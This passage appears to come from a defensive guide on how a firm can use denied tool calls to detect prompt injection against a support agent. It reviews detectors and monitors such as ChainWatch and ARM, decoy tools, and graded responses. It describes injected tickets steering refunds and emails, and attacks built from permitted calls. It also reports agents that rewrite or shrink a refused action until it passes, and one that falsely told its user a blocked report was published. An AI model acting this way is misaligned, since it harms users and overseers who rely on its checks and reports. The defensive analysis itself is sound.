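With GPT-OSS-120B, Policy-Guard blocked 50.4% of the calls in attacked conversations and 38.3% of those in ordinary ones. Measured per conversation, the rate was slightly lower for attacked conversations (38.6%) than for ordinary ones (40.6%). The per-call rates are the relevant comparison for a firm judging whether one refused call is suspicious, and the per-conversation rates are relevant if it opens one investigation per conversation.

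A test with no false alarms may be too small to show that a denial signals an attack. Tool-Guard blocked nothing in the 621 ordinary conversations handled by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. By the rule of three, its true rate of blocking in ordinary conversations could still be almost 0.5%. With the same models, it blocked something in about 4% of attacked conversations. If 1 session in 1,000 contained an attack, the chance that a session with a denial contained one could therefore be less than 1%. The upper limit on the false alarm rate is actually higher than 0.5%, because the rule of three assumes independent conversations, and the researchers made most of these by changing names and order details in 23 original tasks.

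### Denials that carry more weight

A firm doesn't have to treat all denials alike. In another test in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini summarised a document and emailed the summary. The team ran five trials with an attack in the document and five without. Under one policy, the agent could list only files up to its own security clearance and could not email people with a lower clearance.

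| Denied action | Denials in five trials with an attack | Denials in five trials without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Listing files above the agent's clearance | 9 | 5 |
| Emailing a recipient with a lower clearance | 2 | 0 |

The agent asked for too many files in every ordinary trial, so a denial for that is weak evidence of an attack. It tried to email somebody without clearance only when the document contained an attack. Ten trials with one attack text aren't enough to estimate a rate reliably, but they show why the firm should calculate a separate rate for each rule and tool.

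The support assistant's task also helps the firm judge whether a denial points to an attack. Suppose a staff member asks the assistant to refund £80 and the check refuses because the limit is £50. The staff member probably forgot the limit. If the staff member asked only about the policy on late parcels, the task needed no refund, and the same denial is harder to explain as a mistake. The firm can compare the denied tool with the tools that similar requests have needed before.

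An investigator can also check where the denied call's arguments came from. If the assistant had read a customer's text before the call, that alone is weak evidence of an attack, because the assistant searches the corpus in almost every session and many searches return tickets. The evidence is stronger if the £480 appears in a ticket but not in the staff member's request or the order record.

Suppose this is true of 90% of denials caused by an attack and 5% of benign ones. The likelihood ratio is 90 / 5 = 18, which raises the 3% from the earlier calculation to about 36%. The 90% and 5% are invented, and the firm would have to measure its own. The firm should also not multiply ratios for several clues unless they are independent. For example, a refund that the task doesn't need is also likely to have an amount that the staff member never mentioned, so counting both clues at full weight would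 exaggerate the evidence.

### Decoy tools

A decoy tool is in the agent's list of tools but has no legitimate use, and its code only records calls to it. Security teams have long used fake files and accounts in the same way, because nobody doing ordinary work should touch them. The firm might offer the assistant a tool called `export_all_customers` and state in its description that no support task requires it. The check would deny every call to it.

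The 0.01% benign rate in the calculation could apply to a tool like this, but the firm would have to show that it does. Models sometimes choose the wrong tool, and a staff member might ask for a list of customers without knowing that the tool is a decoy. By the rule of three, the firm would need about 30,000 ordinary sessions without a call to the decoy before it could claim a rate below 0.01%.

The calculation also assumes that 80% of attacks would trigger the alarm, which is unlikely for a decoy. A ticket that asks for a refund, for example, gives the model no reason to export customer records. If only 5% of attacks led to a call to the decoy, the probability that such a call came from an attack would fall from 89% to about 33%. That would still justify an investigation, but the decoy would miss 95% of attacks, so it is useful as an addition to other alarms.

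A call to a decoy tool does not prove that there is an attacker. In Shen and colleagues' test of outdated policies, the defender's own documents led agents to call decoy tools. Those decoys looked like tools the agent might need, so the result is weak evidence about tools labelled as unnecessary. Even so, investigators should check the firm's own documents as well as customers' tickets.

### Repeated denials after the same document

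A planted ticket can affect every session that retrieves it, so the firm can group denials by document. Suppose 20 sessions retrieve one ticket and 5 of them contain a denial. If 2.6% of benign sessions contain a denial, the firm would expect about 0.5 such sessions in 20. The chance of 5 or more would be about 1 in 7,500 if denials were independent across sessions.

This is much stronger evidence than a single denial, but several denials can also follow the same ticket without an attack. If the assistant has retrieved each of 10,000 tickets 20 times, about one of them will reach 5 denials by chance. The denials are also not independent, because sessions that retrieve the same ticket tend to be about the same subject. Staff who ask about damaged parcels may often want refunds above £50, and those requests will produce denials whichever tickets the search returns.

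The firm can deal with the second problem by comparing sessions that retrieved the ticket with sessions on the same subject that did not. If 25% of the sessions that retrieved it contain a denial and 24% of the others do, the refund limit explains the denials better than the ticket does.

An attacker could also use repeated denials to hide an attack. Anyone who can open tickets could plant several that cause harmless denials, so that staff start to ignore the alerts. Grouping denials by document limits this problem, because staff can then deal with every denial linked to a ticket in one investigation.

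### Attacks made of permitted calls

An attack that uses only permitted calls produces no denial. In chain A, the firm's written rules permit the email that discloses another customer's data. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* gives another example, from AgentDojo. The user asked for a hotel for 1 to 5 May with a good rating and a price below a set limit, and injected text told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates. FORGE's rules did not check the rating or the price, so the booking went through in three runs.

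The absence of a denial is also weak evidence that a session is safe. Suppose again that 1 session in 1,000 contains an attack, and that 8.5% of sessions with an attack and 2.6% of benign sessions produce a denial. A session with no denial then has a 0.094% chance of containing an attack, compared with 0.1% for all sessions.

Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, propose using the order of calls to detect such attacks. Their design places a program between the agent and its Model Context Protocol servers, where it sees each call and its result. It works in three steps:

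1. It turns each call into 20 numbers that describe, among other things, the kind of tool, how sensitive the arguments are, whether data came from an earlier call, and whether the result contains text that looks like an instruction.
2. A hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unseen states from a sequence of observations, assigns each call to one of six attack stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement or exfiltration.
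3. Five rules look for suspicious patterns in the last ten calls.

One ChainWatch rule blocks a call that sends data over the network if it comes within five steps after a late-stage call that reads data. Another warns when the session jumps forward by two or more stages. In a banking example, an agent checks a balance, lists the saved payees, adds a new one and transfers money to it. A check that looks at each call separately might allow all four. According to Narayan and colleagues, ChainWatch would warn when the agent adds the payee and block the transfer.

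Narayan and colleagues describe the ChainWatch detector as a design specification and did not run it in this study. They evaluated it by working through five attacks on paper, using feature values they assigned for illustration. The probabilities in the hidden Markov model are also design choices, which they intend to replace with estimates from labelled sessions. They found no existing benchmark with suitable data. In one example, a jump between stages produces a critical alert, although under the rules it should produce only a warning.

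The five attacks can't show how often ChainWatch would raise a false alarm, because none of them is an ordinary session. Narayan and colleagues say their rules target patterns that don't occur in benign work. The support assistant may be a counterexample, because chain A and an ordinary email about a customer's own order both resemble the pattern ChainWatch would block. The permitted-readers rule can distinguish the two without inferring an attack stage.

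## What happens after a denial

When the authorisation check denies a call, the agent software usually inserts an error message in place of the tool's result and runs the model again with the planted ticket still in the input.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a denial in Claude Code returns to the model as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar message in the company's coding agent, Codex. Both companies also give the model the reason for the denial.

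### Four ways to continue

After a denial, the agent can:

- finish the user's task without the refused call
- stop
- ask a person for approval
- propose another call, which may repeat the refused one, alter it or use a different tool

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside the company, the automatic reviewer denied seven of 10,000 actions. The agent continued with a safer alternative after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

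A call made after a denial can be a sensible correction or a second attempt at the attack. In AGATE's tests, a model rewrote a refused deletion and the new version passed. A harmless retry can also be refused. In an airline test by Yu and colleagues, a customer confirmed a booking, but it failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking the customer. NOMOS refused the second call because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent then explained the problem and transferred the customer to a person.

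Models differ in how often they stop when a tool refuses a request. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on questions that their document collections could not answer. When the search tool refused such questions, three of the agents declined to answer 83.7% of the time on average, up from 24.4%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, although an instruction in the prompt raised it to 17.3%. The tool refused because information was missing, not because the agent lacked authority, so these rates do not apply to a denied refund. The results still suggest that a firm should test whether its own model follows the instruction in a denial message.

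An agent may also stop after a denial and falsely report success. In one experiment in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026), a check refused four attempts to publish a report. Each time, the agent did not retry and told the user it had published the report. The support assistant's software should therefore show staff each denial directly, whatever the model writes in its answer.

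### Task completion after a block

Singh and Srinivasa gave a coding agent small jobs in a software project, some with hostile instructions planted in the project's files. They compared several controls. A guard checked each proposed call, and a sandbox restricted the files and network connections that a running tool could use. In two of the set-ups, a separate program sent approved web requests from outside the sandbox. In an early pilot, they counted how often the agent still finished the user's job after a control had blocked something:

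| Controls | Attack runs with a block | Of those, job finished | Ordinary runs with a block | Of those, job finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 6 | 6 | 0 | – |
| Sandbox | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Both, with approved requests sent from outside | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| The same, plus a check for secrets in requests | 7 | 7 | 0 | – |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 2 | 0 |

The agent finished the job in all 24 blocked attack runs and in neither of the two blocked ordinary runs. The design of the jobs helps explain the difference. The user's job never required the attacker's action, so the agent could still finish the job after a control blocked that action. Both blocked ordinary runs were repeats of one job that required an upload, which the sandbox blocked.

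The evidence is limited because the 24 runs come from at most seven attack scenarios, with two repeats of each under each set of controls, and all of them used one small model. The test for whether a job was finished could also be weak. In a later repeat of the pilot, the test in one scenario required only that a status file not be empty, and the file already contained text at the start.

That repeat also shows that an agent can finish the user's job even when an attack succeeds. The agent passed the test for the user's job in all 70 attack runs, including 11 in which the attack did harm. In chain B, a staff member could get a correct answer about late parcels while the assistant paid the attacker.

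A further experiment recorded what the agent did after a refusal. In 18 of the 26 runs with a refusal, the agent next wrote a permitted report, and the run ended with the job finished and no harm detected. In the other eight, the agent made no further call four times, tried something different three times and repeated the refused action once. These figures mix attack and ordinary runs, so they are better evidence of what the agent may do after a refusal than of how often it does each thing.

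### What a refusal can disclose

A refusal can reveal a fact even if the agent never receives the protected data. Suppose `read_customer` returned "access denied" for a real customer and "no such customer" for an unused number. An attacker who got the assistant to pass on that message would learn whether a particular person is a customer. After many attempts, they could work out which records exist and which actions the firm restricts.

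In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) uses the title term for an attack that provokes a denial, then sends out information inferred from that denial through a later call. A check that tracks only returned data misses the leak, because the refused call returned none.

The firm can limit what a denial reveals by deciding whether a call is authorised before looking up the record, and by giving the same reply whether or not the record exists. Identical replies still reveal that a call was refused. If the check refuses only some calls, the pattern of refusals shows roughly where its limits are.

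### How ARM links a denial to the next call

Chinaei's defence is a monitor called ARM, which sits between the agent and its tools. It keeps a provenance graph, in which points represent calls and data, and arrows show what may have influenced what. A denial enters the graph like this:

1. The model proposes a call, and ARM adds it to the graph with arrows from the data it uses.
2. If a rule refuses the call, ARM adds a denial to the graph, with the tool, the arguments and the reason.
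3. When the model proposes its next call, ARM draws an arrow from the denial to that call. Chinaei calls this a counterfactual edge, because the call might have been different without the denial.
4. Before the new call runs, ARM traces its arrows backwards. If it finds a counterfactual edge on any path, it refuses the call.

ARM cannot detect whether a denial influenced the model, so it treats the next call as influenced by the denial. Under a separate rule, it also refuses any call that depends on data from a source below a set level of trust.

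Chinaei compared ARM with a simpler baseline that looked for each argument in the history of earlier tool calls, without tracing where the value originally came from. The other rules were the same in both systems. Three constructed scenarios tested the difference:

| Scenario | Final call | Baseline | ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor refuses to let the agent read a password file | An email stating that the file exists | Allow | Deny, because of the link to the denial |
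| The agent reads an untrusted email and passes its text through a formatting tool | An email containing the formatted text | Allow | Deny, because the text came from an untrusted source |
| A contact record has a trusted name and an untrusted email address | An email to that address | Allow | Deny, because ARM tracks each field separately |

Only the password file scenario involves a denial. ARM refuses the read when the path matches a list of sensitive files, whether or not the file exists, so the denial doesn't establish what the email claims. The scenario still tests whether ARM blocks a call that follows a denial.

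The full check took less than a millisecond in each scenario, which is negligible next to a model's response time. Chinaei built the scenarios by hand to match ARM's three additions, so ARM's success in them does not show how well it would do against varied attacks.

Chinaei expects false alarms, because a harmless call can follow a denial. He also expects ARM to miss attacks in which the information passes through several calls or comes out later, but he didn't measure how often either happens.

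False alarms could be frequent. About one in nine of FORGE's airline trials contained a denial without any planted document, and ARM would refuse the next call in each of those sessions that continued. If a shop's agent tried to change an order before identifying the customer, it should look the customer up next, but ARM would refuse that call too. As written, the procedure could keep refusing calls, because the refused lookup is also a denial that ARM links to the following call.

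A firm could reduce these problems by applying the rule only to sink tools and letting the link expire. The assistant could then keep searching and reading after a denial, but could not send email or pay refunds for a while.

### A graded response and its costs

The firm rarely knows right away whether a denial came from an attack. It can respond automatically with steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, and keep more disruptive steps for cases with further evidence.

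With a uniform error message, the model receives the same short text for every denial, such as "This action is not available." This discloses less than an explanation would. For example, telling the model that refunds are limited to £50 also reveals that a £48 refund would pass.

If a denial gives no reason, the agent cannot easily correct an honest mistake. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, where nobody attacks the agent. One version of its check reported only that the call had not run, while the other also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

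| | Bare message | Message with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later completed properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. The explanation helped models correct refused actions, though few did so in either version. The bare message produced more blocked calls, so the wording of the message also affects the denial count.

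*Environment Steering* (2026) favours fuller explanations. After a denial, its system returns the broken rule, specific advice and the records the model should use to rebuild the arguments. For the support assistant, a reasonable compromise is to show the full reason to the staff member and record it in the log, but keep it out of the model's input.

**Suspending outbound tools for the session** means that the software refuses every further email and refund until the session ends or a person lifts the suspension. This also stops a reworded call that the ordinary rules would allow. The staff member has to send any legitimate email or issue any legitimate refund by hand.

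Singh and Srinivasa tested a similar rule that took effect when the agent read a file containing secrets, rather than after a denial. No secrets leaked in the attack runs. In the two ordinary runs where the agent read the file, the rule blocked ten calls, including several attempts to encode a public file, and the agent ran out of steps before finishing.

Coding agents usually wait for several denials before stopping. Claude Code hands control to a person after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if there is nobody to ask. Codex interrupts its work after 3 in a row or 10 within a window of 50. These limits let long sessions continue, but they are too loose for chain B, where a smaller refund could go through after the first is denied. The firm should suspend refunds after the first unexplained denial.

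**Removing the suspect document from the input.** The software can leave the ticket out the next time it runs the model. Restarting from the staff member's request is safer, because the model's earlier output may repeat the ticket's instructions, but it takes time and may lose useful facts. Leaving out the ticket also doesn't suit chain A, where the staff member needs help with that ticket.

Restarting can also provide evidence. If the model proposes the refund in several runs with the ticket and in none without it, the ticket probably caused the call. These runs should use the test copy, so that no refund can go out.

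**Human review.** A person reads the ticket, the request and the denied call. This takes staff time, and people review badly when they see too many prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their usual permission prompts, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

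The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic ran the study to compare people with its own automatic reviewer. Reading one suspicious ticket also differs from approving a stream of commands. The result is still a reason to send reviewers only a few cases, each with the evidence attached.

**Withdrawing the document from the corpus** protects later sessions, but colleagues can no longer find whatever was useful in the ticket. The firm should keep a copy outside the corpus as evidence and to restore the ticket if the suspicion proves wrong.

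If a retrieved document led to the denied call, somebody has to find the other sessions that retrieved it and examine the calls in each one, including the calls that ran. This search works only if the log lists the documents each session retrieved.

### The denied refund in chain B

A staff member asks about late parcels. The search returns four wiki pages and the attacker's ticket. The model then proposes a £480 refund, which the check blocks. Suppose the check has no rule based on the task, so a £48 refund would still pass.

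The software returns the uniform message and suspends `issue_refund` and `send_email`. This doesn't affect the staff member, whose question can be answered without either tool. If the model now proposes a £48 refund, the suspension blocks it.

Next, the software searches the session's text for the amount and the customer number. Both appear in the ticket but not in the request, so the software restarts the session without the ticket, and the assistant answers from the wiki. The staff member sees a note that the assistant tried to issue a refund.

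A reviewer then reads the ticket. If the customer only reports that a £480 parcel never arrived and asks for a refund, the customer may be honest and the model may have mistaken the complaint for an instruction. The reviewer should then pass the ticket to a colleague who can handle the claim. If the ticket contains instructions for the assistant to pay without asking staff, the reviewer can confirm an attack.

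After confirming the attack, the firm withdraws the ticket and repeats the original search to make sure the ticket no longer appears. Suppose the log shows 14 other sessions that retrieved it. Three contain a denied refund of £480, ten contain no refund call, and one contains a refund of £48 that ran. The firm would have missed the £48 refund if it had counted only denials. It checks the payment company's statement for that refund and for any others to the same customer. It also looks for other tickets from the same customer, and for answers that staff may have copied into the wiki.

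### Revising the threat model

The £48 refund should be added to the threat model as a new attack chain. The entry document is the same ticket. The agent runs a search, attempts a refund that is denied, and then issues a smaller refund that goes through. That last call requires a staff member's request for that refund, which nobody made. In the logs, this chain would appear as a denial followed by a smaller refund to the same customer, perhaps in a different session.

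The firm may also narrow its policy. It could allow a refund only after a staff member has entered the customer and the amount in a form, and limit the total that one customer can receive in a week. The first rule would stop the £48 refund, and the second would limit the damage if a staff member's account were misused. Before adopting either rule, the firm should test both against past legitimate refunds to see how many they would have refused.

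If the investigation finds no attack, the rule behind the denial may need correcting. Yu and colleagues describe a rule that blocked tools until the agent had identified the customer. It also blocked the two lookup tools the agent needed to do this, so the condition could never have been met. They found the error while translating the written policy and exempted both lookups. A firm that finds such an error through a denial can save the refused call as a test that the corrected rule must allow, along with some unauthorised calls that it must still refuse.
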